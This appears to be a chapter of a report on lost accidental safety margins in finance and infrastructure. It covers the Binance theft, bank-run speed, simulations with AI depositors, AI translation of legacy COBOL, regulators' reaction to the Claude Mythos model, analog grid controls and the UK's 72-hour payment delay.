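The United States blames North Korea for the 2016 theft and for a much larger one on 29 October 2026, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Hackers took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. An analytics firm quoted in The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026) said the hackers had compromised the system that authorizes transactions.

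About half the stolen assets were stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers can freeze these tokens remotely, and Reuters' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026) reported that Tether alone froze nearly $1.57 billion. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could freeze them, and about $2.4 billion in those currencies appears to be out of reach.

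The power to freeze tokens was a deliberate safety margin, and it blocked a far larger share of the stolen money than Bangladesh has recovered in ten years. But freezing does not return the money to Binance, and the amount out of reach is still about thirty times what the thieves took from Bangladesh Bank. The Binance thieves appear to have automated their laundering, because investigators saw thousands of transfers in a short period. An ordinary program could do this, so it doesn't show that they used AI.

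### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

A bank run can empty a bank without any fraudulent orders. Suppose 100 customers have $1 million each in a bank that has invested their money in bonds. The bonds will repay everyone if the bank holds them for several years, but selling them today would raise only $85 million. If all the customers try to withdraw at once, the first 85 get all their money and the last 15 get nothing. A customer who expects the others to withdraw therefore has a good reason to withdraw first, even if the bank would have survived without a run.

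The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of this problem in 1983. Rajan and Ruaño (2026) point out in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* that the model explains why runs happen but not when one will start or how fast it will spread. Deposit insurance removes the reason to run, but in the United States it normally covers only $250,000 per customer at each bank.

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their venture capital investors. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. The Federal Reserve's analysis of the failure (2023) stops on that day and gives only rough figures for the run that followed. It reports that customers withdrew more than $40 billion on Thursday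 and that managers expected to lose more than $100 billion on Friday. California's banking regulator put Thursday's withdrawals at $42 billion.

Jonathan Rose, a Federal Reserve economist, compared this run with earlier ones in the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023). The last two columns below are calculated from his figures.

| Bank | Share of deposits insured | Share withdrawn | Business days | Average per day | Average per day, as a share of uninsured deposits |
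|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | 15% | 30% | 7 | 4.3% | 5.0% |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | 74% | 10.1% | 12 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Wachovia, 2008 | 61% | 4.4% | 15 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | 6% | 25% | 1 | 25% | 27% |
| Signature Bank, 2023 | 10% | 20% | 1 | 20% | 22% |

The last column counts all the withdrawn money as uninsured, which overstates the rate somewhat, particularly for Washington Mutual and Wachovia. Silicon Valley Bank lost deposits about thirty times as fast as Washington Mutual, but only about eight times as fast counting only uninsured money. Insurance accounts for much of that difference. It does little to explain the gap with Continental Illinois, which had nearly as few insured deposits but saw withdrawals only about a fifth as fast.

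Averages also understate the worst day of a longer run. First Republic, another bank that failed in 2023, lost 14% of its deposits on the first day of its run and 23% on the next business day, then 20% over all the remaining days. Continental probably lost well over 4.3% of its deposits on its worst day.

### Faster transfers or closer depositors

After the 2023 failures, regulators partly blamed digital banking for the speed of the runs. Rose thinks they gave it too much weight. Large companies could already move money electronically by the late 1970s, and Continental sold its customers software to do this from their own terminals. An official described the 1984 run on Continental as electronic and "lightning fast", with a calm lobby and employees in tears in the wire room. Even in the Great Depression, most of the money that left banks went by wire.

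Smartphones and online banking have helped households and small businesses more, but Rose estimates that the technology saves them only hours, or perhaps a day or two. Large companies withdrew most of the money in all these runs. Signature's run consisted of only 1,600 withdrawals, averaging $11.6 million each.

Rose finds a bigger difference in who the depositors were. Continental's customers came from many industries, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's shared venture capital backers, who reportedly advised them to withdraw. Many of Signature's depositors were cryptocurrency firms used to paying one another instantly through the bank's network.

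This is a convincing argument against blaming faster transfers, but it doesn't rule out other effects of technology. Rose himself describes Silicon Valley Bank's customers as coordinating through smartphones and social media. In 1984 a treasurer could have sent the money just as quickly, but would have taken longer to learn what other treasurers were doing. First Republic also fits the argument poorly, because its customers withdrew 57% of its deposits within about two weeks even though they do not seem to have shared financial backers to the same extent. By then, however, they had seen Silicon Valley Bank fail.

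Other studies support parts of both explanations. Marco Cipriani and colleagues traced payments between banks and identified 22 that suffered runs in March 2023, mostly because of a small number of large depositors. These banks tended to have weak finances, which fits Rose's account. The evidence is especially useful because most of the 22 survived. Anthony Cookson and colleagues found that banks that people discussed more on Twitter before the crisis lost more market value during it, even after allowing for uninsured deposits and losses on bonds. But share prices are an indirect measure of withdrawals, and people may have discussed the riskier banks more for reasons the researchers could not measure.

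The disagreement matters for regulation. If connections between depositors cause fast runs, supervisors need to know who a bank's largest customers are and whom they listen to. If technology is the main cause, every bank should plan for faster withdrawals of uninsured deposits.

### What closing time gave regulators

When a bank closes for the night, its staff can count the remaining cash, borrow against its bonds and talk to regulators before customers can take more money. American regulators have usually closed failing banks on a Friday evening so that a buyer can reopen them on Monday. Business hours are an accidental safety margin, because banks did not adopt them to contain runs.

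In 1984 regulators announced a rescue of Continental ten days after its run began, when it had lost 30% of its funding. A response that slow would have been far too late for Silicon Valley Bank. At Thursday's pace, the bank would have had no deposits left after four days. Customers had already arranged to withdraw another 62% on Friday, so it could not have lasted even two.

The night gave the authorities time to act, but the bank still failed. Silicon Valley Bank could have borrowed from the Federal Reserve against its bonds, but it had pledged too few of them in advance, had not tested the process in 2022, and could not move more quickly enough to keep up with the withdrawals. California closed the bank on Friday morning without waiting for the end of the day. Over the weekend, the government decided to protect all the bank's depositors, including those above the insurance limit.

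After the October 2026 theft, Binance imposed its own closure, halting withdrawals for more than two days. When it reopened, customers withdrew a net $3.64 billion within hours, or 2.1% of its assets, according to Reuters' *Binance sees spike in withdrawals as exchange returns online* (2026). Those assets, about $173 billion, were close in size to Silicon Valley Bank's deposits. Binance disputed an outside tracker's estimate of $5.81 billion, which would still be only about 3% of its assets. The pause may have calmed customers, but Binance had also replaced 95% of the stolen assets by then and at first allowed withdrawals of only 15 cryptocurrencies, so the effect of the pause alone cannot be determined from this case.

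Nights and weekends are also becoming less reliable at slowing withdrawals. Since July 2023, the Federal Reserve's FedNow service has let banks send payments within seconds at any hour. The Federal Reserve first capped each payment at $500,000, so withdrawing a billion dollars this way would have been slow, but it has since raised the cap. As limits rise, banks will also need to be able to borrow at any hour. A later section covers legal powers to delay payments.

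### When AI agents hold the deposits

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024) that AI could make crises faster and more severe. In their account, a financial institution's AI mostly seeks profit in normal times, but in a crisis it tries to keep the institution from failing. It then has to decide whether to stay or get out, and if it expects others to leave, it should leave first. Because an AI can gather information and act much faster than a committee of bankers, a crisis that once took days or weeks could be over in minutes or hours.

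They also think AI could steady markets after smaller shocks. If the systems quickly assess a bank as sound and predict that other systems will not withdraw money, a rumor may die out before people have time to panic. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not estimate how often each outcome would occur.

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, used language models to test a simple version of the problem. In each simulation, 15 AI depositors decided over 12 rounds whether to keep their money in a bank that would survive if enough of them stayed. They could see the bank's condition one round late but could not communicate. The bank paid withdrawals from its cash first, then by selling assets at a discount.

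The bank failed in 77% of the simulations, although nobody had told the depositors to cause a run. It failed every time with four of the seven models and about half the time with the other three. When depositors could form coalitions whose members agreed to leave their money in place, the failure rate fell to 26%. These agreements helped most when many depositors joined early, before withdrawals had weakened the bank. Members could leave only after giving notice, so the coalitions worked partly by restoring a delay.

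The 77% is not a forecast for real banks, because Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which the bank could either survive or fail, and used copies of a single model for all the depositors in each simulation. The use of a single model makes the experiment particularly relevant to Rose's argument. Customers who have never met could behave like Silicon Valley Bank's closely connected depositors if they all gave the same model control of their money. A mixture of models might be safer, but Fu and colleagues did not test one.

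Rajan and Ruaño also used language models as depositors, but to stand in for people. They connected the depositors through a network based on Twitter activity in March 2023, and found that more connections between depositors at the same bank made runs more likely and faster. The simulation also reproduced the order in which Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic failed. That result is weak evidence that the simulation could predict a new crisis, because they set it up with data from 2023 and the language model's training data may have included the failures.

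In a 2025 experiment for the Bank for International Settlements, Iñaki Aldasoro and Ajit Desai asked a language model to manage a bank's payments during the day. Without special training, it kept cash in reserve and put urgent payments first. This can look prudent for a single bank, but if every bank's AI agent saved cash by waiting for others to pay, payments could stall across the system.

Observed uses of AI agents are much more modest than these scenarios. In 2025 Mastercard, Visa and Google announced systems that let agents pay merchants on a customer's behalf. Buying goods is very different from moving a company's cash out of a failing bank, and AI agents have not caused any known bank run.

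Withdrawals may first speed up in ordinary times, before any panic. Many people leave savings in accounts that pay little interest because moving the money is a nuisance, and banks rely on this inertia for stable funding. It is an accidental safety margin that costs customers interest. Naz Koont, João Santos and Luigi Zingales found that when interest rates rose, deposits, including insured ones, left banks with digital platforms faster than they left other banks. A software agent that checked rates every night and moved the money automatically would probably speed this up. Savers would earn more, but banks would have less time to replace the lost funding.

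Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that central banks set up lending that starts automatically when agreed conditions are met, because officials may not have time to deliberate. This could shorten the response from a night to seconds, but only if a bank had already pledged its bonds. The central bank could also end up lending to a bank that was beyond saving before anyone had checked. A bank can test its side of the arrangement now by borrowing a small sum against its bonds, without warning its staff, and timing how long the money takes to arrive.

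## Old bank software and AI that can read it

At many large banks, the program that updates a customer's balance after a withdrawal is written in COBOL, a language introduced in 1959 that few programmers still know well. The shortage of experts makes the software hard to maintain, but it has also slowed down people who wanted to replace or attack the software. AI can now read and rewrite COBOL, so both groups can work faster.

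### Why COBOL is still running

COBOL mostly runs on mainframes, large computers built to process huge numbers of transactions reliably. Banks typically use it to post payments to accounts, calculate interest and process the day's records overnight. Governments use it for taxes and benefits. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that more than 200 billion lines of COBOL are in use on mainframes. The researchers work for IBM, which sells the machines.

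Many of the programs still do their job, and replacing them can cost far more than running them. In 2019 GAO described an Internal Revenue Service system from 1968 that had helped process more than 154 million tax returns the year before. Running it cost about $16 million a year, including labor. Replacing it would cost $1.6 billion, about 100 times its annual cost, and the IRS expected no savings. Modernizing can also save money. The Air Force expected to spend $12 million modernizing a COBOL system that supports its aircraft, and to save $34 million a year.

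A bank may also not know everything its programs do, because programmers add conditions whenever a law changes or the bank launches a product. Suppose a bank bought a smaller rival in 1987 and promised the rival's savers at least 2% interest for life. A programmer added two lines of code that check for the rival's old branch numbers and apply the minimum rate. The programmer has since retired, the contract is in a warehouse, and the bank still honors the promise only because of those two lines. Anyone who rewrites the program from its manual will leave them out and break the promise.

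### Eleven critical systems

In July 2025 the Government Accountability Office reviewed 69 legacy systems in the federal government and identified the 11 most in need of modernization. They were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight used outdated programming languages, four had hardware or software that suppliers no longer supported, and seven had known security flaws. Only three had complete modernization plans, and the Defense and Energy departments had no plans for theirs.

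The ten systems on GAO's 2019 list cost about $337 million a year to run. Agencies have since modernized three of them, and the other seven still cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems* (2025). Breakdowns also disrupt services. In June 2015, a hardware failure in the State Department's old systems stopped visa processing for 13 days and left a backlog of 650,000 visas.

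GAO's 2019 report lists 65 systems along with each agency's rating of its systems' security risk, which also allows a rough check on whether older systems are less secure.

| Age of system | Number of systems | Rated high or moderately high risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years or more | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Under 40 years | 55 | 16 (29%) |

The difference is too small to suggest that age protects a system, and agencies may be poor judges of their own security. But it also doesn't support the idea that the oldest software is the most dangerous. Nine of the ten oldest systems had no hardware more than six years old, so unlike SACCS, they were old programs on fairly new machines. The 1968 tax system had a "moderately low" rating. By contrast, the Federal Emergency Management Agency found 168 serious flaws in network equipment only 8 to 11 years old, much of which its makers no longer supported. Lack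 of support seems to be a better warning sign than age.

### A weekend at TSB

The British bank TSB separated from Lloyds in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer platform, which its contract allowed until 2024. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of British banks, called that platform "stable, resilient and scalable" in its *Final Notice* (2022). The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and expected to save £160 million a year by moving TSB to a new version of Sabadell's own system. An outside adviser had recommended copying the Lloyds platform instead, according to a separate *Final Notice* (2022) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks' conduct.

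Sabadell wanted to finish by the end of 2017, and the planners worked backward from that date. When the project fell behind, they ran tests in parallel that should have followed one another. The new platform had two data centers meant to share the work, so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test them together, but its supplier, Sabadell's subsidiary Sabis, proposed testing only one. TSB's technology staff agreed informally and did not tell the board. The two centers should have been identical, but TSB (2019) later acknowledged that parts of them had different settings, a mismatch that testing only one center could not reveal.

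TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018. Within about an hour of the Sunday evening launch, some 40 customers had reported seeing other people's finances, and the bank took online banking down to investigate. On Monday only about 10% of internet banking logins succeeded, and 59% of internet payments failed. Customers telephoned instead and waited about 90 minutes, or went to branches where the counter software was crashing. The lockout affected about two million people (Williams, 2019, *TSB board ‘lacked common sense’ in lead-up to IT meltdown*). Fraudsters exploited the confusion, and their attacks peaked at 70 times the normal level, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's independent review, quoted in Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown*. TSB did not return to normal operation until 10 December.

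| What went wrong | Main cause |
|---|---|
| 440 customers could see linked accounts online, usually a relative's | Lost protection: they could normally see these only in a branch |
| 138 people with access to some of a business's accounts could see all of them | Lost protection: limits on each person's access |
| Most internet banking logins failed | The switch: mismatched data centers and a shortage of memory |
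| Telephone lines and branches could not cope | The switch: faults of their own, plus customers who could not log in |
| Disruption lasted for months | Lost fallback: TSB could not go back to the Lloyds platform |

The branch restriction may have been a deliberate rule, or the old website may have lacked the feature, in which case the missing feature was an accidental safety margin for privacy. But as with the telecare alarms on Britain's telephone network, most of the harm at TSB came from how the switch was made. The Lloyds platform's main advantage was that it had handled the load on paydays for years, whereas TSB had to establish by testing that the new platform could do so.

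TSB (2019) estimated that the failure cost it £330.2 million in compensation, repairs, fraud and lost income. The two regulators later fined it £48.65 million, bringing the total to about £379 million, more than two years of the savings Sabadell had expected. TSB also spent £417.3 million preparing for the move, though it received £318.3 million in related income from Lloyds. It expected to recover £153 million from Sabis, but Sabadell owned both companies. The Bank of England announced that the PRA had also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, over his assurance to the board that a supplier was ready.

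Slaughter and May accepted that moving everyone at once is the fastest and cheapest method, but said a bank that chooses it must understand the risks and test thoroughly. IBM, which TSB called in to help, described an earlier project in which a bank ran several trial migrations, reversed them and fixed the faults, then moved staff and selected customers before everyone else. TSB had run a pilot with about 1,600 employees, one for every 3,250 customers. Its board disputes parts of the review and points to nine successful rehearsals and to suppliers' assurances. It also notes that every account balance arrived correct "to the penny". That is true, but correct balances are little evidence that a bank's systems will work when customers use them.

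### How AI translates a program

TSB replaced its old platform with a different one. With AI, a bank can instead translate its existing program into a modern language such as Java. Froimovich and colleagues describe IBM's tool, which first maps which programs call one another and which data they depend on. A developer then chooses a function, such as opening an account, and the tool traces backward to find the code that can affect the result and forward to find what the function can change. It could find the two lines about the 1987 branches this way, but it could not explain why they were there.

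Next, a language model proposes a structure for the Java program. Once the developer approves or corrects the structure, the model translates the COBOL one paragraph at a time, and the developer reviews each piece. Finally, the tool generates tests to check that the new code behaves like the old.

Translating COBOL into Java is harder than it looks. COBOL handles decimal amounts exactly, but Java's ordinary format for fractions cannot store $0.10 exactly. Java has an exact format too, but the translator has to choose it and apply the COBOL program's rounding rule. If a daily interest payment comes to 8.63 cents, a COBOL program that cuts off the extra digits pays 8 cents, while a Java program that rounds to the nearest cent pays 9. COBOL programs can also rely on starting values that the code never states.

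*SEDCoT* (2026) reports that language models translate COBOL much less accurately than mainstream languages, partly because their training data contains far less of it. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) found that a model trained specially on COBOL substantially outperformed general-purpose models at translating between COBOL and Java in both directions. Experienced COBOL developers also found the specialized model more reliable, but human oversight and knowledge of the wider system remained essential. General-purpose models have improved quickly since then, so the gap may already be smaller.

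Even small error rates compound over a long program. If each paragraph has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a program of ten paragraphs has about a one-in-three chance of being error-free. A program of 1,000 paragraphs would need 99.99% accuracy per paragraph to have a 90% chance.

### When matching outputs are not enough

The obvious safeguard is to give the old and new programs the same transactions and compare the results. No general method can determine whether any two programs always behave alike, and Froimovich and colleagues considered such proofs impractical for COBOL and Java. AI has since become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, so they may become practical for particular programs. But someone would still have to describe precisely what the old program and the mainframe it runs on do.

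A comparison tests only the conditions that come up during it:

Chance of missing a fault = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here *p* is the share of transactions that trigger the fault and *n* is the number of transactions compared. If a translated program mishandles one transaction in 5 million and the bank compares 1 million, the bank has an 82% chance of missing the fault. If it then uses the program for 10 million transactions a day, the fault will appear about twice a day. The bank would need to compare about 15 million transactions to have a 95% chance of catching it.

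The formula assumes that faults turn up at random, but many depend on the calendar or on another failure. A test in March will not include 29 February. In an example from the IBM paper, a COBOL paragraph saves a customer's record and, if that fails, sets an error code and stops the program. The Java version handles the failure in a separate block of code. If every save succeeds during the test, that block never runs, so any errors in it would not affect the output.

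AI and older software tools can help here. *SEDCoT* uses symbolic execution, which analyzes the code to find inputs that would send the program down each path. In principle, this could produce a test for the failed save or for a customer from one of the 1987 branches. It cannot determine whether a strange rule reflects a promise or a mistake. Someone still has to decide which program is right when their results differ, and matching results don't rule out an error in both.

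A forty-year-old program has run through leap years, mergers and market crashes, and programmers have fixed many of the faults these exposed. Translating the program could lose some of those fixes, and the new code has not been tested by any of these events.

### The reading that slow work required

A programmer who rewrites COBOL by hand has to read it first. The reading is slow and expensive, but it sometimes uncovers a rule that everyone had forgotten. Fast AI translation removes this safety margin, which was accidental because few managers would have budgeted for the reading as a safety check.

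Suppose a bank has 10 million lines of COBOL. If a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, reading everything takes 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of one person's working time. AI might translate the code in a week. The bank must then either spend far longer on review than on translation or read only a sample. A reviewer who approves page after page of plausible code may also pay less attention than someone who has to write it, for the reasons Bainbridge gave about people who monitor automated plants. Code that seems to do nothing needs particular care, since Knight Capital's losses came from an abandoned function that a reused flag switched back on.

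However, banks could also use the time and money saved by AI translation to be more careful. TSB moved most of its customers at once partly because of the cost of moving them in stages. A bank that can translate its software in weeks could make several trial conversions, discard the bad ones, and run the old and new programs side by side for a year, including the year-end accounts. It would still finish sooner than many projects do now. But TSB's experience suggests that managers may not use the time this way. Its managers cut back the tests to keep to an ambitious launch date.

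Slow replacement also harms people. Agencies did not plan to finish modernizing some of the systems on GAO's 2025 list until 2030 or 2031, and known flaws may remain unfixed until then. If AI shortens that wait by several years, it could prevent more harm than a few translation errors cause.

### Whether obscurity still protects

Old software may also be safer because few attackers understand it. Kevin Walsh, a director at GAO, partly agreed in the agency's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025). He thought learning to break into some very old systems was not worth an ordinary hacker's time, but said that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea "will absolutely do that".

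An attacker needs to know how COBOL and mainframes work in general, and how one bank's programs work in particular. AI can explain the general part, which is in manuals that few people read, to anyone who asks. The details of a bank's programs stay inside the bank until an intruder copies the code, but then an AI that can explain an unfamiliar program to a new employee can also explain it to the intruder. The hackers who robbed Bangladesh Bank prepared for more than a year, and such help might have shortened their preparation.

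This margin therefore shrinks even if the bank keeps its mainframe unchanged, because its managers can't control when attackers learn to understand it.

The shortage of public COBOL code still offers some protection because it makes AI less reliable for attackers as well as for people translating the code. *COBOL-Coder* addresses that shortage for good reasons, but its success weakens the protection.

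### Mythos and the regulators

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organizations access to the model so they could secure their own software.

For old systems, an attacker's skill at exploiting known flaws may matter more than skill at finding new ones. Seven of GAO's 11 systems already had known flaws. The restriction also gained only limited time, because on 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

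In April, Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in an email to banks' technology chiefs. The email became public in July under access-to-information rules (Stanciuc (2026), *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*). It warned that advanced AI could leave banks less time to find and fix flaws (The News International (2026), *Canadian regulator warns banks of cyber threats, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos*). In May, the European Central Bank (ECB) told banks to repair their technology faster, while American regulators had set no formal expectations (Pape (2026), *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*). The ECB then gave banks until 31 October to close gaps in their defenses against AI-related attacks, an order that also covered the European units of four large American banks (Pape (2026)).

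The European Systemic Risk Board and the Bank of England published reports on the risks AI models pose to financial institutions (PYMNTS, *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System*, 2026). By October, banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026). In December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for "quick and dirty" answers and for action on poor patching by large technology companies.

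These warnings mostly concern how fast banks can repair their systems, not COBOL itself, but legacy systems tend to be slow to repair. Suppose attackers used to need 60 days to exploit a newly published flaw, and a bank needed 45 days to test and install a repair. The bank had a margin of 15 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days and the bank's to 20, the repair comes 15 days too late, even though the bank now works more than twice as fast. If the supplier has stopped issuing repairs, the bank may be unable to fix the flaw at all.

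### What defenders gain

AI also helps defenders, who have a considerable advantage when the software is private to a bank. The bank can search all of its own code for flaws today, while an outsider has to steal it first. This advantage is smaller for the commercial software around the COBOL programs, which attackers can buy and study. Project Glasswing aimed to give defenders of other software a similar head start by giving them the stronger model first.

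But a bank that finds a flaw still has to repair it without breaking something else in a program that few of its staff understand, which raises the same testing problems as translation. An attacker, meanwhile, may need only one flaw that works. The Environmental Protection Agency's system on the GAO list has known vulnerabilities that the agency cannot fix without modernizing the system. In such cases, defenders can isolate the system while they replace it.

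AI probably helps a bank more than its attackers if the bank understands its old software and can change it quickly, but helps attackers more if nobody has touched the code for years. A bank with neglected code can start to improve its position without translating anything. It can have AI describe what each program does, then ask its remaining COBOL staff to check the descriptions before they retire. This might uncover the 1987 promise while someone still remembers making it. The descriptions would be as useful to an intruder as to a new employee, so the bank would have to guard them as closely as the code.

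## Building limits in on purpose

Once a bank's old software is no longer obscure, repairing it can't restore the protection that obscurity gave. The usual remedy for losing an accidental safety margin is to design and pay for a limit that does the same job. Legislators, engineers and regulators have tried this for power grids, bank transfers and nuclear weapons, but they have published much more about their plans than about the results.

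### The "retro" bill

In June 2016, six months after the blackout in Ukraine, a group of U.S. senators proposed protecting the American grid by replacing some computer-connected controls with human operators and analog devices. Analog devices work by physical means, such as springs and wired switches, and have no program to rewrite, so an attacker would have to touch the equipment. *King, Risch Reintroduce Legislation to Protect Energy Grid from Cyber-Attacks* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2017) calls this a "retro" approach.

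Manual work shortened the blackout in Ukraine but did not prevent it. The senators who argued that the attack could have been worse if the country had not relied on manual technology were therefore only partly right. Ukraine's experience better supports keeping a manual fallback than removing automation.

Rob Manning of the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for utilities, doubted that the plan was practical. Power Magazine's *Senators Renew Push for Return to Analog in Grid Cybersecurity Bill* reports his view that the grid had become far more complex since analog controls were common, and that going back would compromise newer functions such as handling renewable power. Robert M. Lee, who had helped investigate the 2015 attack in Ukraine, supported analog backups as one tool among several, but warned that utilities would still need other defenses against intruders who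 misuse a system's normal functions, as those attackers had.

The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act took three and a half years to become law. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2018, but the House did not act, according to *Risch, King Reintroduce Bill to Protect Energy Infrastructure from Cyberattacks* (Office of Senator Jim Risch, 2019). Congress enacted it in December 2019 as section 5726 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020. The 2018 Senate version included $10 million for a two-year pilot program at the national laboratories and $1.5 million for a working group, according to Route Fifty's *Plan to Dumb-Down the Power Grid In Name of Cybersecurity Passes Senate*.

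The Department of Energy set up a task force to do the work. The task force produced a searchable guide to more than 75 security standards, a model layout for utilities' control networks, a list of 20 categories of weakness in industrial control systems, and a national engineering strategy, published in June 2022, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)*. A standards body and the organization that runs a leading catalog of software weaknesses began adopting parts of this work, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force Shares Jointly-Developed Work Portfolio* (2022).

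These documents are useful, but the list includes no trial in which a utility installed an analog device and testers tried to get past it. Manning's doubts about whether such devices would work on a modern grid therefore remain unanswered, at least in public.

### Starting from the worst outcome

The 2022 strategy promotes cyber-informed engineering, which means planning for attacks when designing the machinery, not only when securing the network around it. Idaho National Laboratory also developed a more detailed procedure called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. The owner lists the outcomes it could not tolerate, traces the equipment, people and suppliers involved in each, works out how an attacker could cause it, and then changes the design to block that route.

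Brent Stacey, an adviser to the laboratory, explained the reasoning in the Texarkana Gazette's *Senator’s retro plan to frustrate hackers* (2017). He said hackers will always know more about the digital environment, but owners know more about their own engineering and processes.

Take a hypothetical town where a pump pushes water through a main that bursts at 10 bar, about ten times normal air pressure. If someone closes a valve while the pump is running at full speed, the pressure reaches 14 bar. Pressure varies roughly with the square of the pump's speed:

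Maximum pressure ≈ 14 bar × (speed ÷ full speed)²

The control software limits the pump to 80% of full speed, which keeps the pressure to about 9 bar. But an intruder or a faulty update could remove that limit. An engineer can instead fit a smaller impeller, the spinning part that drives the water, so that the pump can't exceed that pressure even at full speed. The town then adds physical limits to prevent its other worst outcomes.

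| Worst outcome | How software could cause it | Limit that software cannot override | What the limit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main bursts | Runs the pump at full speed against a closed valve | Smaller impeller | Less pressure in reserve for a large fire |
| The hospital loses water | Switches the pump off | Hand switch at the pump that bypasses the controller | Staff nearby who practice using it |
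| The motor burns out | Starts and stops the pump repeatedly | Wired timer that blocks a restart for ten minutes | Slower recovery from an ordinary power cut |

It helps to list all the outcomes before choosing any limits. A switch that cut the motor's power at 9.5 bar would be cheaper than a new impeller, but a faulty switch could leave the hospital without water. The timer poses a milder version of the same risk, so the town might set it for five minutes and accept more wear on the motor.

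Physical limits work best when operators never need the dangerous state, so breakers are harder to protect this way. Opening and reclosing a breaker in quick succession can wreck a generator, as Idaho National Laboratory demonstrated in a 2007 test, and a wired timer can prevent that. But a timer can't block malicious commands to open a breaker without blocking proper ones too. A utility therefore also needs crews who can close breakers by hand.

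Physical limits can also make AI safer to use. Misty Benjamin, a spokesperson for the laboratory, told Power Magazine that such devices would "permit broader innovations on the cyber portions of the larger system". With the smaller impeller, the town could let an AI system vary the pump's speed to save electricity, because no speed it chose could burst the main. The AI system could still stop the pump, so the hospital would continue to depend on the hand switch.

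An engineer can check the impeller by closing the valve, running the pump at full speed and reading the gauge. Counting the attacks a limit has prevented is much harder, because an attacker who gives up rarely leaves a record.

### Seventy-two hours for a suspicious payment

Most British bank transfers took about three working days until 2008, when a system called Faster Payments cut the time to seconds. The delay kept people waiting for their money, but it probably also gave some senders time to realize they had been tricked. In 2023, victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades someone to send money, lost £459.7 million. About 98% of this fraud went through Faster Payments, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024).

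Since 30 October 2024, banks have been able to restore some of the delay on suspicious transfers. A payment must normally arrive by the end of the next business day. If a bank has reasonable grounds by then to suspect that someone has deceived the customer, it can take up to 72 hours more to contact the customer or others, such as the police. It must tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it, unless that would be unlawful. It must also cover any resulting interest or charges, but it does not have to compensate a customer who misses a profitable investment.

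The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) warns banks that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious. Banks must release a payment as soon as they establish that it should go ahead, even if some of the 72 hours remain.

The power is selective, so its value depends on how well banks choose which payments to hold. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, and its software flags 90 of the frauds and one in every 1,000 legitimate payments. The bank then holds about 1,000 legitimate payments, or about 11 for every fraud it catches. Better software would reduce that number, and so would staff who can clear a payment with a quick phone call.

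Nobody outside the banks can say how Britain compares with this example. The Treasury forecast a net benefit to businesses of £115.5 million over ten years, with a range of £38.5 million to £231 million. The FCA planned to collect data on how many payments banks delayed, for how long, and how much fraud they prevented, at first by asking firms to provide it voluntarily. In June 2026, Blake (2026), in *Payments*, answered a parliamentary question about how often banks had used the power by saying that the Treasury does not collect such data. The FCA does not appear to have published any either.

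The closest thing to an evaluation of the power to delay payments is Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Regulators commissioned it to study a different rule, which has required payment firms to reimburse most victims of APP scams since 7 October 2024, three weeks before the delay power began. Eight of 23 firms said they had introduced or changed payment delays since 2023. They did not provide comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate.

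Frontier Economics found that the value of these scams over Faster Payments was about 21% lower after the reimbursement rule than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The new delays may explain some of that fall, but the effects of the two rules are very hard to separate because both began in the same month. One firm that had become able to hold and release payments said its losses were about half of what it had forecast. It had also added new detection models and warnings, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of delays either.

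Despite this improvement, reported losses rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, according to figures from the industry body UK Finance that Seers reported for Reuters. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case, while Frontier Economics counts it when it happens. Victims of investment scams can take a long time to notice them, so many of the cases closed in 2025 probably began before either rule.

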